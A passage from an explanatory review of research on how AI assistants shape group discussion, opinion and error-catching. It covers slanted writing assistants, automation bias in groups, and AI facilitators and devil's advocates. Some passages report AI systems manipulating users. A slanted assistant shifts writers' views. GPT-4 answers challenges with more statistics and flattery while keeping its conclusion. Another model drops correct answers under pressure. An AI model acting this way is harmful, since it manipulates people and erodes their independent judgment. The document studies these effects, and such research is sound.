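Writing with AI can also change the writer's own opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in their posts and the attitudes they reported in a survey afterwards. The models of that time were far weaker than today's.

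*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens, using logs from 1,291 of those sessions and interviews with 19 other people who had just done a similar task. The assistant offered a suggestion whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, which is often when people are working out what to say next. Writers then read the suggestion and considered whether they agreed with it, instead of finishing their own thought.

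One participant who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media accepted an AI assistant's critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". In the logs, people whose assistant was critical of social media wrote more about addiction and bullying, while people whose assistant was favourable wrote more about global connections. Some writers were influenced even by suggestions they rejected, because they went on to argue against them and so still wrote about the topics they raised.

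Participants felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested. About 31% of the average essay came from the AI, but participants spent only around 7.5% less time writing.

These results differ from those of Velez and colleagues, whose assistant argued covertly for eight weeks and barely changed anyone's views. This may be because their users seldom raised the subject, whereas everyone in the writing experiment was composing an argument about it and answered the survey straight afterwards. A slanted assistant may have much more influence over people who are still deciding what to say about the subject on which it is slanted.

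An AI assistant that argues the same side to everybody would push both camps in the same direction, and could narrow the range of topics they write about. It would push the camps further apart only if it fitted its suggestions to what each writer already thinks.

### Who stays with whom

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, compared an assistant of that kind with one that also took account of the rest of the group. They ran 60 online sessions with 557 Americans, about nine per session, and split the participants in each session into groups of two to four. Everyone in a session discussed the topic they disagreed on most, such as immigration or gun control. In each of four rounds, they chatted for three minutes and could then stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

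In a third of the sessions, people wrote without help. In another third, GPT-4o suggested messages that stated the user's view firmly, even if doing so was divisive. In the rest, it suggested messages that still followed the user's view but acknowledged the other members' positions and sought common ground. For a user who opposed stricter immigration rules, the first version of the assistant suggested saying that "fear-driven narratives only distract" from practical solutions. When the group included opponents, the second version suggested agreeing that children's safety mattered before adding that "supporting migrants can enrich our community".

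The researchers mainly measured *assortativity*, the extent to which people end up in groups with others who think alike. It runs from −1 to +1. In the earlier example of four people at −2, −1, +1 and +2, assortativity is 0.8 if the two pessimists talk to each other and the two optimists do the same. If the person at −2 talks to the one at +2, and the person at −1 talks to the one at +1, it is −1. The opinions and the gap between the camps are the same in both cases, so assortativity differs only because the people are paired differently.

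With the group-fitted assistant, assortativity fell by 0.135 over the four rounds, a modest but statistically clear change compared with the sessions without AI. The stance-fitted assistant had no measurable effect on assortativity, but it caused the groups' average opinions to drift further apart than they did without AI, so the evidence that it divided people is mixed.

About a third of participants changed groups after each round, whichever assistant they had, and people changed their opinion in only 6.4% of cases. The wording therefore affected which groups people ended up in, not how often they moved or what they thought. The model wrote 45% of the messages in the stance-fitted sessions and 37% in the group-fitted ones, and people sent 96% of these unedited.

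The stance-fitted assistant mainly led people to send more messages, up to 38% more, while the group-fitted one made messages warmer. In the researchers' statistical model, higher numbers of messages were associated with more sorting by opinion, but higher numbers of warm messages were associated with less. People who sent many warm messages and stayed where they were tended to be in a more mixed group in the next round. These links are correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants but not the number or warmth of messages.

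People with the group-fitted assistant also used a warmer tone in the messages they wrote themselves. This is better evidence than the Reddit data that a model's tone can influence how people write, although these people had been reading one another's messages as well as the assistant's suggestions.

The assistant had access to the other members' survey answers, which the participants couldn't see. It may also have hidden some of the disagreement. In one exchange about immigration, people with different views assured each other that local children and newcomers should both feel safe, and hardly mentioned whether the rules should be stricter. Some participants may have stayed with their opponents because they couldn't tell that they disagreed. Huq and colleagues also ask whether such politeness might mask real disagreement.

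Twelve minutes of chat is too short to show whether talking in a group with mixed views moderates opinions, as Sunstein's evidence suggests it can. Huq and colleagues also chose the subjects to make sure that people disagreed. When a user's companions already agreed with them, the group-fitted assistant's suggestions were much like those of the stance-fitted one. On a forum where most people reply to others on their own side, the group-fitted assistant might therefore mostly help them agree.

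## Do groups catch an AI's mistakes or follow it together?

Suppose the four people who disagree about the congestion charge sit on a council committee. They read in a chatbot's answer that a similar charge in another city cut shops' takings by 12%. The model misplaced a decimal point, and the true figure is 1.2%. Four people have more chances than one to notice the error, but all four have read the wrong number before anyone speaks.

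This question has a right answer, unlike most of the political questions so far, so researchers can count how often people accept an AI's error.

### How often one person misses an error

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research for governments, discusses automation bias, the habit of relying too much on automated output, among other risks. It cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment in which 2,784 online workers in the US checked greenhouse-gas figures. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a statement of the firm's emissions in a given year "according to the AI", which the worker marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves so that they could control the errors. They scored the workers' answers on the last seven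 tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. In one case the figure was right but looked wrong to anybody who didn't know a fine point of the rules, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Workers may therefore have missed many errors more because they didn't know the rules than because they trusted the AI. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of these mistakes the suggestions caused.

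Extra effort had a small effect on workers' judgements. About half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They missed more errors than the others but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong.

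Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Sceptics caught more errors than those with favourable views and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. These are correlations, and the researchers had no survey answers from more than half the workers. But the results suggest that a committee made up only of AI enthusiasts would be worse at catching mistakes than a mixed one.

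Experiments like this may exaggerate the problem, because online workers have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs. Other studies of experts doing realistic work did find the bias, but it was much weaker.

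Experts can still have trouble checking a chatbot by questioning it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 management consultants used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, the model produced more statistics in support. When they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept the same conclusion. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one in Naveed and Fain's tests had the opposite fault of abandoning right answers under pressure. In both cases, users could learn little about whether the model was right from how it reacted to a challenge. They might learn more from a colleague who hasn't just read the same answer.

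### Why a group could do better or worse

Suppose three people independently judge a wrong answer from an AI, and each has a 47% chance of rejecting it. The chance that at least one rejects it is 1 − 0.53³, or 85%. If one objection is enough to change the group's mind, the group is much more likely to reject the answer than a person working alone. If a majority must object, the group rejects the answer 46% of the time, slightly less often than one person would. If all three must object, the group rejects it 10% of the time.

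How much extra members help therefore depends on whether the person who notices the mistake can convince the rest. The committee member who spots the misplaced decimal point can show the others the original table, but someone who merely doubts a forecast has no such evidence to show.

The members may also not judge independently. An answer that everyone sees first can act as an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little. If the same cases mislead all three people, adding members hardly raises the chance that anyone objects. Someone who objects may feel outnumbered by the AI and two colleagues, even if the colleagues are only repeating the AI's answer. Asch's experiments suggest that many people in that position would give way.

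### Ninety-two groups and a reoffending algorithm

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals. The AI was COMPAS, an algorithm that several US states have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Online workers read short profiles of real defendants, saw the algorithm's prediction and made their own. After nine practice cases, 93 people judged six more cases alone, and another 233 judged six more in 92 groups, which had to agree on each answer in a text chat.

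Groups gave the same answer as the algorithm in 73% of cases, compared with 60% for individuals. Groups followed it more often than individuals did both when it was wrong (68% against 53%) and when it was right (76% against 63%). These effects largely cancelled out, and accuracy was 57.8% for groups and 55.3% for individuals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither groups nor individuals were very good at telling the algorithm's right predictions from its wrong ones.

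In the chat logs, some groups opened with the prediction; one member's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction." Other groups cited it to support a view they already held. When members couldn't agree, they sometimes went with the prediction: "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

That last habit could explain most of the result. The researchers wanted groups of three, but dropouts left 43 of the 92 groups with only two members. Suppose each member judged cases as the individuals did, the majority decided, and any pair that disagreed went with the algorithm. The table compares this rule's predictions with what happened.

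| | Individuals | Groups, predicted by the rule | Groups, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm when it was wrong | 53% | 65% | 68% |
| Followed the algorithm when it was right | 63% | 77% | 76% |

The match may be partly luck, because the rule treats all cases as equally hard and all members as independent. But the rule shows that groups can rely on an AI more than individuals do without anybody feeling pressure to conform. It also predicts that pairs followed the algorithm's wrong answers about 78% of the time and trios only about 54%, hardly more than individuals. The original data could test this prediction.

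Groups had some advantages. When they correctly overruled the algorithm, their members were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale), possibly because a doubter gains confidence from a colleague who agrees. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Most other fairness measures showed no clear difference.

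Chiang and colleagues also compared groups by how differently their members had weighed a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge before the experiment. Groups whose members differed more relied less on the algorithm but were no more accurate. A group that overrules good advice along with bad can disagree with an AI more often and still be wrong as often.

### A newer test with the opposite result

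*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) found less automation bias in groups than in individuals. In the study, 46 master's students worked on 19 logic puzzles, either alone or in groups of four. Everyone answered each puzzle privately before seeing advice from what looked like a chatbot but was a fixed script. The script was right on the first nine puzzles, to build trust, and wrong on six of the last ten.

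The researchers counted automation bias only when a right answer became wrong after bad advice, which happened less often in groups. Groups also ended up with more right answers (75–79%) than individuals (69%) or the script (68%).

Two differences in design could explain why this result contradicts the earlier one. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can usually demonstrate the answer to the others, so one dissenter has a fair chance of persuading them, but nobody can demonstrate that a stranger will not reoffend. The students had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas Chiang and colleagues showed people the prediction along with the profile.

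Some of the student groups discussed each puzzle and agreed on an answer before seeing the advice. They accepted bad advice less often than groups that saw the advice first, but they also rejected good advice more often. Natali and colleagues suspect that the early discussion had hardened the groups' opinions. These groups also had only one minute to consider the advice, while the others had two.

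The researchers conclude that discussion with other people improves performance the most. Their figures for the groups that talked first don't clearly support this. Combining the members' private answers would have given 38 errors. Discussion reduced these to 32, and the advice, with another minute of discussion, reduced them to about 19.

The paper reports only six groups, though its error counts fit seven, so one unusually good group could have changed the result. The experiment is too small to overturn the finding from 92 groups, but it gives a reason to doubt that groups always follow an AI more than individuals do.

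### When several AIs agree

The committee might try to protect itself by asking several chatbots. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of one, three and five AI advisers on 260 people in an online experiment in Japanese. The participants worked alone, so the only group was the panel. They made 50 predictions about one of three subjects: whether somebody earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. They answered, read each adviser's prediction in turn and answered again.

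The advisers were simple statistical models, each correct in exactly 70% of cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time. With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating from 64% to 68%. Accuracy on reoffending did not differ significantly. Five advisers did no better than three on any subject.

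How much people relied on the advice depended on whether the panel members agreed with each other. A larger panel did not generally make people rely on it more. The table shows what people did when their first answer conflicted with the majority of a three-member panel.

| Subject | Gave up a right answer: unanimous panel | Gave up a right answer: one dissenter | Corrected a wrong answer: unanimous panel | Corrected a wrong answer: one dissenter |
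|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting adviser roughly halved how often people abandoned correct answers, much as one ally did in Asch's experiments. But the dissent also made people less willing to correct their own mistakes. People became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after split advice. When a panel of five split three to two, seeing the advice did not make people significantly more accurate, which may be why the larger panels gave no extra benefit.

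Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three will be right in 34.3% of cases and all three wrong in 2.7%, so their unanimous answer is correct about 93% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is correct only 70% of the time, no better than one adviser's answer. A user who sees three matching answers usually can't tell how independent the advisers' mistakes are, and different chatbots do share some of their errors.

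Participants' reports suggest that most treated agreement as information and did not feel pressured. Their average ratings of pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Some did feel pressure, and one wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring." On the income task, people with three advisers felt less that the decision was their own (3.14, versus 3.87 with one adviser and 4.21 with five). But this was the only significant difference among ten questions on each of three subjects, so it may well be due to chance. In another experiment with 88 people, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers names, faces and a chatty tone, which changed neither accuracy nor reliance.

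The danger for a committee is that all but one of its members consult a chatbot before the meeting and arrive with the same answer. They would appear to have reached it independently, and the member who worked the figure out by hand would have to disagree with all of them.

### How an AI changes what people talk about

An AI can affect a group even when its members don't accept its answers. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments on how people talk to each other during and after contact with an AI.

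In the first, 97 people answered customers' complaints using one of two randomly assigned versions of ChatGPT, one that wrote warmly and one that wrote formally. Each person then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used. The researchers counted how many words in each utterance had also appeared in the text that person's chatbot had written. To allow for words that anyone discussing complaints would use, they also counted the overlap with text that the other version had shown to somebody else. The averages were 3.00 and 2.79 words, so people picked up about one extra word from their own chatbot in every five utterances. The effect was small, but it lasted after people had stopped using the chatbot.

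In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a video call solving a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. A voice assistant called the "Puzzle Master" interrupted at fixed intervals. It gave half the teams useful hints and the other half misleading or irrelevant ones. Its voice was either human or robotic. The messages were recordings, so the teams could not question the assistant as they could a real chatbot.

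After each of the assistant's messages, teams talked more about whatever it had just mentioned. They also adopted some of its terms, even though most participants didn't trust it and 77% didn't regard it as a member of the team. Use of its terms for the main parts of the puzzle rose by 15 percentage points when it was helpful and sounded human. The rise disappeared when it gave bad hints in a robotic voice, but the published estimates imply a rise of about 11 points when it gave bad hints in a human voice, so poor advice alone did not stop teams from adopting its language.

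Teams that got bad hints in a human voice agreed less about strategy and seldom said "we", while teams that got bad hints in a robotic voice showed the strongest signs of cohesion. Riedl and colleagues suggest that the latter teams united against an assistant that was obviously an outsider. If so, a plainly bad AI may harm a team less than a bad one that sounds like a colleague.

That comparison rests on five teams of each kind. The reported test for the survey on strategy also appears to treat the 69 people as independent, although they had just spent 40 minutes influencing one another. Every team worked with an assistant, so the differences in cohesion can't show whether having an AI is better or worse than none. The measures also concern talk and agreement, and a team that discusses a misleading hint may be rejecting it.

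The finding on attention is better supported, because the researchers compared each team's talk about a subject just after the assistant mentioned it with the same team's talk at other times. It matters for catching errors because a committee that spends time on the chatbot's 12% has less time for what its members know from other sources.

### When people ask the AI instead of each other

A group can catch a mistake only if its members show one another their work. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that people who use language models for work tasks become less inclined to ask colleagues for help. One participant said that asking for help after using AI privately "felt more vulnerable and like more of an imposition". People found it easier to ask in a shared AI workspace, because colleagues could already see the context and the asker's effort.

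*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes similar trouble in teams working to a deadline. One team noted that AI was a "multiplier for personal work not team work". In another team, a summary produced with Claude had so many unexplained acronyms that teammates struggled to understand it. The paper hypothesises that private AI sessions draw attention away from shared work, but it had no comparable teams without AI to test this.

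By contrast, *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) found that software teams that had adopted AI more fully had less fragmented communication, and that adoption was unrelated to how often people coordinated. This too is a correlation, and well-run teams may adopt AI sooner. AI's effect on communication probably depends on whether colleagues can see what the AI was asked and what it answered.

### What would settle the question

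Good evidence shows that individuals often miss an AI's errors, especially when they lack the knowledge to spot them. The evidence on whether groups do better or worse is much weaker. The largest direct comparison found more overreliance in groups, but its participants were strangers with no expertise, and its algorithm was right little more than half the time. Modern chatbots are right far more often on many subjects and give reasons for their answers. Discussing those reasons might help a group spot a mistake, or the reasons might make the mistake more convincing.

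It is also unclear whether AI makes groups' decisions worse. Chiang and colleagues gave every group the algorithm's prediction, so they could show that groups followed it more than individuals did, but not whether the groups would have decided better without it. To find out, researchers would need to test individuals and groups, each with and without an AI, on questions with known answers, using far more than six or seven groups.

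These results don't establish groupthink either, because a group's final answer doesn't show whether anyone held back doubts. Researchers could find out by recording each member's private opinion before and after the discussion. Natali and colleagues collected private answers at the start, and a real committee could do the same before anyone uses the chatbot. Its members would then at least know whose initial view differed from the AI's answer.

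## Can an AI bring out dissent and unshared information in a group?

A committee member who has doubts, or is the only one who knows an awkward fact, can help the others only by speaking up. Schlesinger said little against the Bay of Pigs invasion in the meetings, and the students in Stasser and Titus's experiment mostly discussed what they all knew. Researchers have tried to solve both problems by adding an AI to the conversation. The AI may ask quiet members for their views, keep track of what people have said, or argue against the option the group is about to choose.

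### A facilitator without the answer

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave a hidden-profile task to 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten criteria, such as teaching and funding, and everyone knew that the right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members saw the ratings on four criteria, and each member also saw the ratings on two criteria that the others did not see. The table shows the number of "exceptional" ratings.

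| Who could see them | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only member 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only member 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Going by their own information, member 1 would choose A, member 2 would choose B and member 3 would choose C. Member 2 is the hardest to convince, because she has to hear about all three of A's hidden strengths before she ranks A above B.

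The groups talked by text for at least five minutes, and then each member voted separately. A third of the groups had no AI. In another third, each member had an AI facilitator whose messages only they could see, and in the rest, a shared facilitator wrote to the whole group. The AI could not see the ratings, so it could learn about the candidates only from the chat.

The system checked for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment:

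- A summary scored higher when people were discussing several criteria at once or asking what they had covered.
- A nudge scored higher when someone had been silent for the last eight to ten messages, or had praised a candidate without naming any ratings.
- A devil's advocate message scored higher when all three members agreed quickly and nobody had objected.

An intervention scored lower if the AI had used it within the last five messages. If the highest-scoring intervention scored above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message for it in fewer than 75 words. If somebody posted in the meantime, the system dropped the message and started again. In a devil's advocate message, GPT-5 named the group's favourite, picked a rival and gave strong reasons for it, without inventing any ratings.

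### More right answers and more agreement

Without AI, 15 of the 46 groups (33%) voted unanimously for A, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) with private AI facilitators and the same number with a shared one. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment is too small to estimate its size precisely.

Groups without AI mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about A, compared with 1.9 for groups with private facilitators and 2.3 for groups with a shared one. Only the increase with the shared facilitator was statistically significant. For a given amount of discussion, groups with private facilitators repeated facts already known to everyone about half as often as groups without AI did.

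The groups with AI also sent nearly 60% more messages of agreement, such as "I can agree with A too", and voted unanimously more often. Córdova and colleagues report the difference in unanimity as odds ratios, which match the counts in this table.

| Final vote | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for A (right) | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for B or C (wrong) | 8 | 11 | 12 |
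| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous groups chose the right candidate about two-thirds of the time with or without AI (65% without it, 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one). So the AI mainly helped groups agree when they would otherwise have split. Groups that picked a candidate at random would have been right only a third of the time, so the AI did more than push groups to agree on any candidate. But a few more groups also agreed on the wrong candidate with AI.

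The scoring probably makes the AI look more useful than it would be on a real committee. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A, but many real committees would have appointed A on a two-to-one vote.

The bonus also encouraged unanimity, because members earned it only if all three chose the best candidate. Someone who still preferred B after the other two had settled on A could earn it only by voting for A too. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether the last member to agree changed her mind or just went along.

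### Which part of the facilitator helped?

The experiment doesn't show whether the devil's advocate improved anything. Every group with AI could receive summaries, nudges and devil's advocate messages, and nearly every participant received a summary. The devil's advocate reached 56% of participants with private facilitators and 76% of those with a shared one. Comparing groups that did and didn't receive it wouldn't settle the question, because the AI sent it to groups that were agreeing quickly, and such groups may differ in other ways. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to switch it on and off at random while keeping the summaries and nudges.

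The summaries may account for much of the result, because they listed how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far, and that count determined the right answer. Few real committees have such a simple rule for choosing a candidate.

The nudges also had an unusual advantage. The shared facilitator's instructions listed the criteria on which each member had private ratings, so the facilitator could ask the right person about A's teaching without having the rating itself. In an ordinary meeting, nobody can tell the facilitator who holds the missing information.

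Having enough information did not always lead groups to agree on the best option. In 15 of the groups without AI, every member had enough information to see that A was best, yet only nine of those groups voted unanimously for A. With AI, 23 of 31 such groups did. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private facilitators may have helped people give proper weight to facts that contradicted their first choice. That would explain how groups with private facilitators could decide better without sharing significantly more information.

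Some of the success may also have been luck. In 11 groups with AI, no member had seen enough specific ratings to justify choosing A over both rivals, but six of these groups chose A unanimously. Perhaps someone had told the group that A was exceptional in three areas without naming them.

### When more sharing doesn't help

An earlier experiment with twice as many groups found no significant improvement in decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for an international sporting event. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a person or GPT-4o, whose job was to draw everyone out and track pros and cons. GPT-4o got more information into the discussion, mainly by getting the least active members to contribute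 more. But neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

The starting positions may explain the difference. In the city task, every member's own facts pointed to the same wrong city. In the hiring task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the groups began in disagreement and always included someone with reason to prefer the right answer. An AI may be better at sustaining an existing disagreement than at creating one. However, Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model, timed its messages to the conversation and added a devil's advocate, and any of these could also explain the difference.

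Asking people for information can even make decisions worse. In a master's thesis, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, Hsu (2026) tested an AI in three-person hidden-profile discussions on the messaging app LINE. Depending on the group, the AI asked members for information, pulled together what they had said, did both, or stayed out of the discussion. Groups whose AI stayed out made the most accurate decisions.

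The AI that only asked questions brought out more unshared facts, but the groups made worse decisions. Hsu attributes this to people having more to think about and no help combining it. The AI that only combined information was more pleasant to work with but drew out too little that was new. Doing both offset some of the drawbacks of asking questions, which may be why Córdova and colleagues' mixture worked. In Hsu's experiment, though, even the mixture did no better than an AI that stayed silent.

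The results also depend on what information the AI has. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave a hidden-profile task to 81 teams, some of which had a teammate based on ChatGPT. Teams with an AI decided more accurately than all-human teams when the AI had all the facts. When it had only some of them, as a human member would, these teams did no better than all-human teams, partly because they mistrusted the AI and used its information badly.

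An AI that had all the facts would largely remove the hidden-profile problem, since anyone in the group could ask it. But it can't have a fact that one person noticed and never wrote down, and the group may need that fact.

### Speaking up for a junior member

Other researchers have tested AI devil's advocates without the summaries and nudges. An early study, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), had a language model challenge groups' conclusions in risk-prediction tasks. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), the groups examined the information more carefully, and their decisions could improve "under the right conditions". The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because language models have improved so much since then.

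Disagreement is harder when the other members have power over the dissenter. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 Koreans into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe option and the junior's an ambitious one. The seniors also decided whether the junior deserved a bonus, so contradicting them was risky.

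Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments, mostly as questions. In the other 12, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. *Psychological safety* is the feeling that one can speak up without suffering for it.

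| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The researchers had expected the private channel to make juniors feel safer, but juniors felt less safe with it. The table understates the drop because its column without AI averages all 24 juniors. Lee and colleagues' 2025 experiment seems to have used the same 12 groups that had only counterarguments, because the juniors' safety scores with AI are identical. Those juniors averaged 3.67 without AI, so they felt slightly safer with it, though the rise could be chance. The juniors with the private channel must therefore have averaged 4.83 without AI, and their average fell to 3.17 with it. The averages for each set of juniors come from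 only 12 people.

Interviews suggest that the private channel failed partly because seniors ignored the AI. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored the AI's own arguments, but they knew when the ignored argument was one they had sent through it. Juniors also had to follow two conversations at once and wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on. One complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal.

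The AI's own counterarguments did make juniors more satisfied and feel less marginalised. One participant said of the AI's dissent, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out." A single ally gave people similar relief in Asch's experiments.

However, the decisions hardly changed. Across the experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether following the junior more often would have led to better decisions. Such an AI could also make a junior feel heard without giving them more influence, and managers might be satisfied with that.

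### Dissent that nobody believes

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth distinguished between authentic dissent, where the dissenter believes what they are saying, and assigned dissent, where they are playing a part. Lee and colleagues cite her work among the evidence that a human devil's advocate lacks authenticity and may lose the group's acceptance. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* notes that people given the role can also struggle to argue for something they don't believe, and their objections may be superficial.

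An AI avoids some of these problems because it can argue fluently for any option and has no friendships or promotion to lose. But its dissent is still assigned. The seniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment took the AI less seriously because they noticed that its position shifted with the group's consensus.

A committee has reason to give a devil's advocate's objection less weight than a sincere one. Suppose the committee thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and one member objects to 60% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. Her objection is three times as likely if the plan is bad, so it should raise the committee's estimate that the plan is bad from 50% to 75%, even before she gives her reasons. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the committee learns nothing from the objection itself and should keep its estimate at 50% unless the advocate's reasons are good.

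The seniors who ignored the AI were therefore right to give its disagreement no weight in itself, but wrong if they also ignored its reasons. Even those reasons are of limited use in a hidden-profile task, because an AI that has only read the chat cannot supply a fact that one member hasn't shared. It can only make that member more likely to mention it.

### A teammate who always disagrees

Constant dissent has costs. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) had 905 people work in groups of three on one of three tasks: ranking equipment for survival after a winter plane crash, discussing a dilemma about a self-driving car, or inventing a film plot. Most groups included one or two AI agents with ordinary names and casual typing. The researchers didn't tell participants about the agents until afterwards. Some agents were supportive, and others were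 contrarian, questioning assumptions and challenging any emerging consensus.

In groups of two people and one AI, a contrarian agent lowered psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. Raters who didn't know which groups included an AI also scored these discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower for quality. A supportive agent raised the quality score by 0.59 standard deviations and had no clear effect on psychological safety.

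The quality score reflects raters' marks for sharing ideas, engaging with others and moving towards a synthesis. A teammate who keeps objecting will tend to delay a synthesis even if the objections are good, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the dissent was unhelpful. The contrarian agents also used more negative and moralising language than people did, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of disagreement from those of unpleasantness.

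The contrarian agents may even have helped on the survival task. Everyone ranked the equipment alone before and after the discussion, and Yan and colleagues compared the rankings with an expert solution. People who worked with one other person and a contrarian agent improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. But people who worked with two supportive agents also improved more, by 0.62 standard deviations, so disagreement may not have been the cause. The exercise is a well-known one from the 1980s, so the model's training data may have included a good ranking. Neither kind of agent clearly improved performance on the other two tasks.

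A group could therefore feel worse and still learn more. If a manager judged an AI devil's advocate by how much people liked the meeting, they might remove one that was working. But if they looked only at the group's answers, they might not notice that people had become afraid to speak.

### Letting people argue their own side

An AI could help people who really disagree to argue better, instead of supplying the opposing view itself. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) proposes this, drawing on the theory of cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that people reason mainly to persuade others and to check what others tell them. On this theory, confirmation bias looks less like a defect, because it makes each person search hard for evidence for their own side.

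A bias towards one's own side can divide the work of finding arguments between people who disagree. Suppose two members of the committee disagree about the congestion charge. If both spend an evening looking for arguments on each side, they will probably find the same familiar ones. If the pessimist looks only for evidence of harm and the optimist only for evidence of benefit, each has twice as long for one side and may find something less obvious. The next day, each also has a motive to look for flaws in the other's case.

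De Jong and colleagues suggest three steps before the group meets:

1. Each person forms a view without AI, so that the members don't all start from the same suggestions.
2. The AI helps each person to express that view clearly and find support for it, even with a little flattery.
3. The AI raises likely objections, so that people can repair or drop weak arguments.

The confrontation then takes place between people. De Jong and colleagues doubt that an AI makes a good opponent in the discussion itself, because it has no beliefs or stake in the outcome and people may defer to it too readily. The seniors in Lee and colleagues' study showed the first of these problems, but they did not defer to the AI too readily.

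No experiment has tested this proposal. It works only if the members disagree at the start and care more about finding the right answer than about winning. Four pessimists who followed the same steps would probably become more extreme.

The second step could also backfire in a mixed group. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts from a chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme, and people who are more certain of a view may be less willing to give it up when a colleague finds a flaw in it. Natali and colleagues suspected that groups that agreed on an answer before seeing advice had become less willing to change it. The third step may prevent this, but only an experiment could show that.

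### Timing, audience, tone and disclosure

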